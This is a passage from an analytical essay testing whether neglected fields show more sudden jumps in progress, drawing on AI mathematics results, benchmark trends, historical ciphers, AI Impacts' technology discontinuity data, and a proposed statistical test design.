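AI models solved the last problem a year later. In July 2026, AFP reported in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* that two Chinese companies, RedNote (also known as Xiaohongshu) and Huawei, had announced perfect scores. RedNote was the first, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, according to *Наздогнав людей* (2026) on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Deedy Das, an American investor,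 then gave the same problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math, and said that all four scored 42.

| Year | Best AI score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28 (silver) | Problems translated by people; up to three days for a solution |
| 2025 | 35 (gold) | Ordinary language; contest time limit |
| 2026 | 42 (perfect) | Ordinary language; contest time limit for official entries |

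The best IMO score rose by seven points, or one problem, each year, which looks smooth. But the real gain between 2024 and 2025 was larger because the conditions became stricter. Scores also stop at 42, so they can't show how far the 2026 systems exceeded the ability needed for a perfect score. Still, anyone who had seen the silver medal had good reason to expect gold soon. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI warned in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that the baseline was already high and that some exciting results would reveal little new.

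### What the bet says about neglect

Christiano called theorem proving a field with low investment more than three years before AI won gold, so he did not choose that description to explain the result. That makes the bet a more useful test than the arguments over AlphaGo or EfficientZero. But he gave no figure for the investment, and his description was out of date by the time AI won.

The gold medal is compatible with the neglect explanation, but just as compatible with the view that progress in mathematics had been held up by a missing idea, so it hardly changes the odds between them. It does count against Christiano's estimate of how far extra spending could take a neglected field. He had accepted that easy gains were available and still gave gold only an 8% chance, so a forecaster who accepts the neglect explanation can't work out from it alone how large the next jump will be.

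The size of the winning project raises another difficulty. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's team consisted of three people who worked toward gold for two months, or half a person-year in total. Under the earlier hypothetical formula for gains from new effort, that would bring only about three months of progress even in a field with 20 person-years of past work. The team could do so much because it started from one of the most expensive general-purpose models in the world and used general training methods instead of a specialized theorem prover. The project was tiny if measured by the number of people aiming at the Olympiad, but it belonged to the most crowded part of AI if measured by the money and compute behind the model.

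Huawei targeted the contest more directly the following year. The Chinese report *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌* (钟, 2026) describes Huawei's entry, which got a perfect score of 42, as a system tuned for contests, with tools for algebra and geometry, rather than a general-purpose model. Targeting seems to have mattered less by then, because Das got the same score with models that anyone could use for other work.

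### When money reached AI mathematics

The first serious teams started work before the first big gains. In early 2022 OpenAI had a theorem prover that could solve many easier contest problems and two from the Olympiad. One person in the discussion of the bet thought few people were trying to improve on the existing tests. Meta published work on theorem proving later that year, and in November 2023 the trading firm XTX Markets announced a $10 million prize fund for AI that could win Olympiad gold. DeepMind's silver medal came eight months later. From late 2024 the makers of general-purpose models also trained them heavily on mathematics, where a program can often check the answers.

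This order fits the neglect explanation, since performance improved little while hardly anyone was trying and rose quickly once large companies joined in. But the explanation also predicts that jumps will become rarer as more teams enter a field. By July 2026 at least seven companies had systems that had won gold or answered every question correctly, so AI mathematics was no longer neglected. If the added teams had used up the easy gains, progress should then have become steadier.

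In June 2026, it seemed that the neglect explanation might hold. Husain reported in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* that the leading models still did worse than top mathematicians on First Proof, a test with research-level problems. Within five months, AI had helped to prove the most famous open conjecture in mathematics.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, describes how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026, found with the company's AI model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

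Few people predicted this. In July 2025, just after the gold medals, Willison (2025) quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt, who asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not." Litt pointed out that contestants average an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. He acknowledged that AI might soon overcome the obstacles, and it did so 16 months later.

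Whether the field was neglected depends on how effort is measured. Generations of mathematicians had worked on the conjecture or related questions, making it one of the most heavily studied problems in mathematics by total number of people. But probably few worked on it directly in any given year, because an attempt was so likely to fail. Pure mathematics had also never had much money or compute compared with AI, and AI companies brought far more of both than the subject had seen before.

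Christiano defines a field to include every method of doing the task, so human mathematicians count, and their long history of effort makes the field crowded. Counting only AI projects would let someone call the problem neglected, but it would define the field by the winning technique, which Christiano's definition was supposed to prevent.

The size of the jump is harder to measure, because a proof either exists or doesn't, so the task has no natural trend. The hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, and the share of zeros for which mathematicians had proved this gives a partial measure. That share was at least two-fifths by 1989 and at least five-twelfths by 2020, an increase of one-sixtieth in 31 years. At that pace, mathematicians would have needed another 1,085 years to reach all of the zeros. Under AI Impacts' formula, the proof would therefore be a jump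 of 1,079 years.

The fraction of zeros covered did not measure how close mathematicians were to a full proof, because even a proof covering 100% of them in this statistical sense would leave room for exceptions. A smooth rise in AI's mathematical ability could also have produced a sudden result once it reached the level the problem required. To find out whether this happened, researchers would need scores from the same models on many problems of increasing difficulty.

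The Riemann proof is nevertheless a problem for the neglect explanation. An assessor who had classified AI mathematics in the summer of 2026 would have called it crowded, and the largest single result in its history followed within months. A supporter can reply that the proof was an unusually visible product of steady improvement, which may be right, but that reply does not rely on neglect.

Byrnes had used the conjecture to suggest that a proof can be hard to find without being complicated. The first proof had 17 million lines of Lean. Five days later somebody posted a version with 76,000 lines, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that it was also correct. The shorter proof is still long, but the reduction gives some support to Byrnes's point.

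### Whether the best-funded models jumped

General-purpose models are the fairest test of whether well-funded AI progresses smoothly, because they attract the most money. Reasoning models, the largest change in how general-purpose models work since 2021, sped up progress on Epoch AI's index but did not cause a jump.

The change was abrupt on narrower tests. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its first reasoning model solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American math Olympiad team. GPT-4o, released four months earlier, had solved 13%. Competition mathematics was already a popular test for language models, so this looks like a jump on a task that many well-funded companies were trying to improve on. Without a longer record of scores on the same exam, it is uncertain how many years of earlier progress the jump equals. OpenAI's lead was also short, because the Chinese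 company DeepSeek published a model with similar results the following January. A good idea that rivals copy within months fits Christiano's view much better than one that leaves them far behind.

More recent records show the same mixture. Epoch AI (September 2026) found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, had been rising by about 14 points a year. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, November 2026). At the recent pace, a five-point rise takes about four months. The model was ahead of the trend by less than that, because some gain was already expected in the time since the previous record. An OpenAI model roughly matched its score about a week later.

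METR measures the length of software tasks that an AI system can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the figure for the best model was about an hour, and METR estimated that it had been doubling every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) put it at up to 27 hours. Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, which would have taken 33 months at the old pace but took 20. Progress was therefore about 13 months ahead of the old trend, and it was spread across many models. Each doubling took about 4.2 months on average, and METR put the latest pace at one every 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

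ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve without instructions. When it launched, the leading models scored under 1%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026). By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026).

| Measure | Change | Lead over the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 to 174 with one model | At most 4 months |
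| METR's time horizon | 1 hour to 27 hours in 20 months | About 13 months, over many models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% to 79% in eight months | No earlier trend |

The apparent jump on ARC-AGI-3 came on a new test, whose designers had chosen puzzles that the models of the day couldn't solve. Nobody could have worked on it earlier, so its first months resemble those of any neglected task, even though the companies that entered were already spending enormous sums on reasoning in general. The setup also made a large difference. Mowshowitz reported in another article that month, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

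On the broad measures, progress sped up but didn't jump. This is good evidence for Christiano's expectation that heavily funded AI improves without sudden leaps, but weaker evidence for the neglect explanation. Broad measures are smooth partly because they average over many tasks, which can hide jumps in individual ones. The 2024 exam results show that a narrow ability can rise abruptly in a crowded field with little effect on the index.

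### Ciphers that nobody had invested in

Historical codebreaking, a much smaller field, changed within weeks in the autumn of 2026. AFP reported in *‘Mixed feelings’* (October 2026) that people had used general-purpose AI models to solve dozens of historical ciphers, some of them centuries old. Carter Church, an engineer, took six hours with GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said AI had solved most of them since mid-September.

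Historical ciphers were surely neglected. A few historians and hobbyists worked on them with little money and no large computers, and the solutions had almost no commercial value. Tomokiyo's list existed before the solutions did, so nobody chose it afterward to make the change look sudden. The neglect explanation, taken as worded, clearly succeeds here.

The usual story behind the neglect explanation doesn't fit ciphers, though. DeepMind assembled a team and a great deal of compute to play Go. No company assembled a team to read old letters, and Church's six hours were a trivial addition to the work others had already done. Nobody corrected the underinvestment in ciphers. Ciphers benefited because the companies had invested in something else.

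Jumps like the one in ciphers are better treated as a separate kind, in which steady progress in a crowded field suddenly becomes good enough for a neglected one. If the billions spent on general-purpose models counted as investment in ciphers, they would also count as investment in every other task those models can do, and no task would be neglected. The size of these jumps should depend on how weak the existing specialist programs are. Ciphers had few good ones. Specialist chess programs have improved for decades, so a better general-purpose model does not change the best play in chess.

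This kind of jump is awkward for both sides. It gives Yudkowsky an example of an ability that appeared within weeks, with no earlier rise in spending on the task to signal that it was coming. But it came from mainstream AI, where Christiano said the important advances would happen, and several companies had models of similar strength.

Part of the burst may also have come from more people trying once a few had succeeded. Models from earlier in the year may already have been able to solve some of the ciphers. Anyone with access to those models could check by giving them the same letters.

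## Testing the explanation across many technologies

People discuss Go, protein folding and the Olympiad because something dramatic happened in them. A fair test of the neglect explanation needs many fields, including ones where nothing happened. The largest existing collection is AI Impacts' historical study, carried out between 2015 and 2020. It examined 38 trends, from ship size to syphilis deaths, and found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress. These came from only 63 events, because one event can cause a jump on several metrics. Ten of those events produced a jump of more than a century's progress that clearly broke with the earlier trend.

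These numbers don't measure how common jumps are, because AI Impacts specifically looked for jumps. It collected about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora and by offering a bounty, and found others by searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. It also left out metrics that almost nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, because it expected those to jump for uninteresting reasons. That was sensible for its purpose, but it removed the most neglected metrics, so the study can't show whether those jump more often.

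*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports one result that bears on Christiano's view that jumps account for a minority of progress. Clear jumps of more than a century's worth of progress contributed an average of 14% of the total progress in a trend. That is a small share for trends chosen because they looked jumpy, although it rises to 38% in trends with at least one such jump. The average also combines crowded and neglected fields.

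### Features and main purposes

The finding closest to the neglect explanation comes from sorting the metrics by what they measure. Some measure a desirable feature that isn't the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. Others approximate the main purpose, such as how much cotton one worker can clean in a day with a cotton gin.

| Type of metric | Trends | Jumps of more than ten years | Jumps per trend | Trends with at least one jump |
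|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 13 |
| Product's main purpose | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 |

Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, had already suggested a reason to expect this pattern. When people care about a metric, they search hard for ways to improve it and usually find many small ones. This is a version of the neglect explanation that emphasizes targeting, and the table fits it well.

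The averages make the evidence look stronger than it is. The study's public spreadsheet lists every jump, and all 73 jumps in product features come from five areas: ship size, the height of structures, bridge spans, altitude records and speed across the Atlantic. Ships and tall structures account for 46 of them. The same event often appears several times. For example, the Pyramid of Djoser appears under three measures of height.

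Nineteen of the 73 jumps come from two measures of British warship size, and they depend on the researchers' assumption that ships grew by a fixed amount or a fixed percentage each year. A steeper curve that speeds up toward a particular date fits the data better. If that curve was the real trend, all 19 jumps disappear.

Comparing how many trends had any jump, 13 of 16 against 2 of 6, gives less weight to a few trends with many jumps. If both types of trend were equally likely to have a jump, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 5% of the time. This calculation assumes the 16 trends are independent, which they aren't.

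Grace also pointed out that product features may be easier to measure, which would make researchers more likely to choose them and to notice their jumps. A feature can also attract a lot of effort without being a product's main purpose. Shipping companies competed for decades to have the fastest liner across the Atlantic, yet the study counts crossing speed as a feature.

### The effort column

Grace's list of questions the study left open starts with whether trends jump less often when people put more effort into improving them and aim it more directly. The researchers' spreadsheet has a column for a guess, from 1 to 5, at the effort directed at each metric, but only 15 of the 88 jumps have a score, and all 15 are for the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Another column, for whether a large spike in effort caused the jump, is empty.

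The spreadsheet doesn't record who made the guesses. Whoever did must have known the outcomes, because the sheet lists only jumps. It therefore has no scores for comparable moments when a trend stayed smooth, so even a full column couldn't show whether effort makes jumps rarer.

The few scores that exist show how hard neglect is to judge. In 1884 the steamship Oregon set a speed record ten years ahead of the trend. The researchers counted the crossing as the same jump in two metrics, how fast passengers could cross the Atlantic and how fast a military payload could. They scored the effort as 4 for passengers, which makes that field crowded, and 1 for the payload, which makes that one neglected.

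If anything, the scores run against the neglect explanation. The five entries that broke clearly with the earlier trend have an average effort score of 3.4, compared with 2.4 for the ten less certain ones. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, which was more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend in message speed, has a score of 4. The 15 scores are guesses and all concern a single ocean, so they are hardly evidence of anything, but they don't support the explanation.

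Rick Korzekwa, one of the study's researchers, later returned to the same cases in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022). He looked for patterns in how important inventions arrive, but didn't score effort or test the patterns statistically. He thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one of his four patterns was mostly wrong.

He observes that the first version of a new technology almost always has little practical value, as Christiano expects. But he also notes that penicillin, which was extremely valuable, took about ten years longer to develop than it might have because scientists doubted or misunderstood it. This fits poorly with Christiano's claim that valuable problems attract many people.

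### Cases that fit and cases that don't

Several of the ten clearest jumps fit the neglect explanation well. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, sent shells far higher than anything before it. Its makers wanted to frighten Paris from 75 miles away, and Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but hadn't been worth building. The SS Great Eastern of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, seemingly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought a giant ship was a good idea. The ship lost money for years, and nobody built a larger one for about forty years. Korzekwa notes that many records for ships and buildings needed no new technology, only someone with the means and desire to build them.

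Other jumps are harder to explain by neglect.

| Event | Metric | Approximate jump in years | Effort score | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | 4 | A different technology replaced ships |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers | 351 | 3 | Aircraft reached the necessary range |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | 7,000 | None | New physics, followed by sudden spending |
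| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | 500 | 3 | Rockets reached the necessary range |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | None | A material that theory seemed to rule out |

### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* equates this jump to around 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate.

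The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, was large. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, puts its cost at $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, and at 0.4% of American economic output in its peak year. In the 2021 conversations between Christiano and colleagues, Christiano first said the project had used a large fraction of the country's resources for killing people, then corrected this to a couple of percent of munitions spending. The true figure is slightly lower, at 1.2%, based on the $183 billion that *The Production Record*, a chapter of an official history of the American air forces, gives as the cost of the whole munitions programme.

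The Manhattan Project can support either side, depending on how the field is defined. If the field is munitions, it was one of the most crowded in history, and the project produced an enormous jump with about 1% of the total spending. Yudkowsky fears something similar in AI. But most of the $183 billion spent on munitions went to manufacturing, with nearly a quarter of the total going to aircraft alone. If the field is research on explosives, the jump looks like the result of sudden spending, because the project was presumably far larger than all earlier research of that kind.

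But the decisive event was a discovery in physics, and a lack of money doesn't seem to have held the bomb back. Grace notes that a few years before the bomb even physicists generally thought it impossible, so nobody had considered the investment and rejected it. Once people took the idea seriously, they thought it deserved a significant share of national output.

More effort might not have made progress in nuclear weapons smoother. A nuclear explosion needs a minimum amount of material, called the critical mass, to keep the chain reaction going. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* argues that if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and spent a little on weapons every year, they would still have had no nuclear weapons until they built a very powerful one. If so, extra researchers could have changed when the jump happened, but hardly how large it was.

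A supporter of the neglect explanation can still argue that armies presumably cared more about cost than weight, and that the data, though poor, show no jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, building one more early bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, while TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. Including the cost of the project raises the bomb's figure to $111,000.

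Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence. He told Christiano there was surely some graph on which nuclear weapons looked like business as usual, especially one of destruction per unit of spending. Even cost per ton leaves out the delivery effort, which armies cared about. One plane could deliver a nuclear bomb, while the same power in ordinary bombs needed many planes and crews, so Grace thought the full cost of using the weapons might have jumped after all. Choosing between these metrics in hindsight gives a supporter as much freedom as choosing between measures of neglect.

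### Thresholds of range

Aircraft flew for 16 years before one crossed the Atlantic without stopping. They were getting faster and flying further all that time, but their speed couldn't count toward the record for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the flight in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best liners, so years of steady improvement in aircraft appeared in the record all at once.

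Hardly anyone would call this neglect, because the Daily Mail newspaper had offered a large prize and several crews were preparing to compete for it. With more competition, the flight might have happened slightly earlier, when aircraft were slower, but there would probably still have been a large jump.

Missiles were even less able to improve on earlier speeds gradually. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must be launched fast enough to reach its target. By Grace's rough calculation, crossing the narrowest part of the Atlantic takes a speed of about 7,000 knots. The fastest earlier aircraft in the study's record reached 288 knots. Any ballistic missile that crossed the ocean in the 1950s was therefore certain to beat the record by a huge margin, however many engineers were working on it.

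Grace points out that someone could have predicted the missile jump by watching the speed of rockets, which was rising faster than the speed of aircraft. This supports Christiano's view that people can usually foresee a new technology. It doesn't support the neglect explanation, because observers who tracked rocket speeds would have been less surprised whether or not the field was crowded.

Yudkowsky thinks AI has thresholds of this kind. He compared GPT-3 to a self-driving car that handles 99% of situations on the road but is almost worthless economically. Christiano answered that GPT-3 was held back much more by being "dumb" than by failing to cover every case. If Yudkowsky is right, a crowded field could improve steadily for years and still change the world abruptly.

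### Superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance when it is cold enough. After the first one was discovered in 1911, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose by about 0.4 degrees a year. A theory published in 1957 explained how superconductors worked, and physicists understood it to rule them out above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C).

In 1983, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller gave up on the usual metal alloys and began testing oxides. Three years later they found a ceramic that superconducted at around the supposed temperature limit. Other researchers quickly tried similar materials, and in 1987 one of these superconducted at over 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of the old trend.

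Christiano's definition of a field would include everyone looking for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, and the study didn't record how many people that was. Supporters of the neglect explanation can say that almost nobody was testing ceramics, but that describes a neglected idea rather than a neglected task. The timing also fits the explanation poorly, because the first ceramic was only modestly ahead of the trend and the large jump came after other researchers had rushed in.

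Of the three kinds of case, this one is perhaps the most relevant to AI. A widely accepted theory had discouraged people from looking in the right place, and adding researchers who believed the theory might have changed nothing.

### A less selective survey

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. The people who compiled the list presumably weren't thinking about jumps. Sempere judged that 19 of the technologies had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the list.

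Sempere reached most of these judgments by reading each technology's Wikipedia entry, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. Of the eight technologies on his list that AI Impacts had investigated, he thought seven had plausibly had a big jump, but AI Impacts had found jumps in only three, which is some evidence that he did see too many. He guessed that a stricter investigation would leave about four clear and large jumps among the 50.

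The survey has no scores for effort, but it allows a rough check on whether narrow fields jump more often than broad ones. Sempere sorted the technologies by breadth and found big jumps in 24% of each group, while broad fields had more medium-sized jumps. The groups are small and he judged breadth partly by intuition, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that a broad field averages out the jumps of its parts.

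One commenter on the survey recalled that several of AI Impacts' jumps had been jumps in spending. Another agreed, but wanted to separate these from jumps in technology because spending is easier to predict. This commenter estimated that a five-year secret American AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $1 trillion, 10,000 times as much as the largest AI projects at the time, which cost about $100 million. But the computing power used in the largest experiments had been growing so fast that the project would be slightly less than four years ahead of the trend.

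By that reasoning, even extraordinary spending could not have produced a ten-year jump in AI at the time. But the result depends on how quickly spending was already growing. If the trend had been half as steep, the same project would have been nearly eight years ahead.

Sempere's own example of radar is a further complication. During the Second World War, several governments paid for large parallel efforts to improve it, and progress was so fast that he counted it as a jump. The field was crowded by then, so a sudden influx of effort can evidently cause a jump, even if long-term crowding prevents one.

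### How to run the missing test

Nobody has yet chosen a set of crowded and neglected fields without regard to jumps and compared how often jumps occur in each group. This test would be slow but not especially difficult.

Researchers would draw 225 fields at random from a list compiled for another purpose, such as a public catalogue of AI benchmarks. They would keep only fields whose scores are well below any maximum and that have at least five earlier records, so that there is a trend to compare new results with. They would publish each field's task and metric before collecting anything else.

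The researchers would then define what counts as a jump. AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is reasonable, but a statistical rule would be better than a researcher's judgment for deciding whether a jump broke clearly with the trend. For example, the rule could require the new result to fall outside the 95% prediction interval calculated from earlier data. Dividing a jump by yearly progress makes it look larger in slow fields, so the researchers should compare crowded and neglected fields that were improving at a similar pace.

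Next, at least two people would independently score each field on researchers, money, compute and engineering. These coders should not know what happened afterward. That is hard to arrange for historical cases, because anyone who reads about explosives research in 1940 already knows what followed, but it is easy if the jumps are still in the future. The coders would rank the fields on each measure and combine the four ranks by a rule fixed in advance. The researchers would call the lowest third neglected and the highest third crowded, which gives them 75 fields in each group without having to invent a threshold for crowding.

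The two sides would then register their forecasts for the next five years. A supporter of the neglect explanation might give each neglected field a 20% chance of a jump and each crowded field a 5% chance. The rival forecast should ignore how much effort each field receives. The simplest version would give every field the same 12.5% chance. A better version would give higher chances to fields whose past progress came in uneven steps, since those fields are probably more prone to jumps.

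Finally, they would wait five years, during which somebody would have to record every serious new project as it started, including those that later failed.

### How many fields it takes

The number of fields comes from a standard formula for comparing two rates:

fields per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances of a jump in crowded and neglected fields. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that isn't there to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 5% and 20%, the calculation is

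7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.16) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 72

A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 76, so the test needs about 75 fields in each group.

| Rate in crowded fields | Rate in neglected fields | Fields needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | About 75 |
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 0.5% | 2% | About 860 |

The last row shows that the most dramatic jumps are too rare for the test to concentrate on them. In AI Impacts' study, clear jumps worth more than a century of progress occurred about once in a thousand years per trend, or 0.5% in five years, even though those trends were unusually jumpy. The 5% rate is more realistic for jumps worth ten years of progress. It corresponds to 1% a year, Sempere's rough estimate for technologies that have a big jump at some point.

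The researchers need more fields, about 103 per group, if they test the four measures of effort separately and want to claim success when any one of them works, because each measure must then meet a stricter standard. They also need more fields if jumps tend to happen together. A new general-purpose AI model can now improve performance on dozens of tasks in the same week, as it did with historical ciphers, and those improvements are not independent results. If fields came in clusters of five whose outcomes had a correlation of 0.2, the test would need 1.8 times as many fields, or 135 in each group.

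### What would count as failure

The forecasts make it possible to score every outcome. A jump in a neglected field multiplies the odds in favour of the neglect explanation by 20 ÷ 12.5, or 1.6, and a jump in a crowded field multiplies them by 0.4. Each field without a jump also changes the odds, but by less than a tenth. Suppose the two sides agree beforehand to treat odds of 20 to 1 as decisive.

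| Jumps in 75 neglected fields | Jumps in 75 crowded fields | Odds on the neglect explanation against its rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 47 to 1 for | Supports it |
| 12 | 7 | 2 to 1 against | Undecided |
| 9 | 9 | 90 to 1 against | Refutes it |
| 7 | 12 | 5,500 to 1 against | Refutes it |
| 2 | 2 | 4 to 1 against | Undecided |

The result in the third row would refute the claim that neglected fields jump four times as often. A much weaker effect would still be possible, because a test of this size can't rule out a difference of a few percentage points. But a weak effect would give supporters much less reason to dismiss AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2.

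In the second row, the odds moved slightly against the explanation even though neglected fields jumped more often than crowded ones, because the seven jumps in crowded fields were nearly twice as many as the explanation's supporter forecast. The last row has too few jumps to separate the two forecasts, and both would have been badly wrong about the total. The result should also count as undecided if hardly any serious projects entered the neglected fields, since the jumps the explanation predicts would then have had little chance to occur.

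The two sides would have to agree on how to treat jumps that come from general-purpose models. Counting them as jumps in neglected fields would favour the neglect explanation even though nobody had suddenly invested in the task. The safest course is to decide whether the main score will include these jumps, then publish the score both with and without them.

### Secret projects and reverse causation

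Secrecy would bias the test toward the neglect explanation. According to Stine, War Department officials obtained practically unlimited funding for the Manhattan Project from congressional leaders who knew almost nothing about it. A coder scoring atomic weapons from public sources in 1943 would have called the field neglected. The jump two years later would have seemed to support the explanation, even though one of the most expensive research projects in history had caused it.

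The researchers could correct the scores when hidden projects came to light, but a few corrections would change the result. The first row of the table has 15 jumps in neglected fields and four in crowded ones. If one of the 15 turned out to have happened in a secretly crowded field, the odds would be about 12 to 1 instead of 47 to 1, which is too low to settle the question. Three such cases would make the odds roughly even. Hidden projects matter most in AI, where companies keep much of their best work private.

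Even a clear result wouldn't show that effort makes progress smooth, because people may prefer to join fields that are already smooth. A funder could test which causes which by offering large prizes in a random half of the neglected fields, so that chance determined which fields attracted more people. If effort makes progress smooth, the fields with prizes should jump more often in the first few years, as newcomers use up the easy ideas, and less often after that. If those fields kept jumping long after they had filled up, lumpiness would be the better explanation.

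Neither version of the test could include a field as crowded as the development of the most powerful AI. A random sample of benchmarks would come mostly from small fields, and even the top third would receive a tiny fraction of what the leading AI companies spend. Researchers could check whether jumps became steadily rarer from the lowest third to the middle and the highest. That would make it more reasonable to extend the pattern to fields more crowded than any in the sample, but Christiano's forecast would still depend on doing so.
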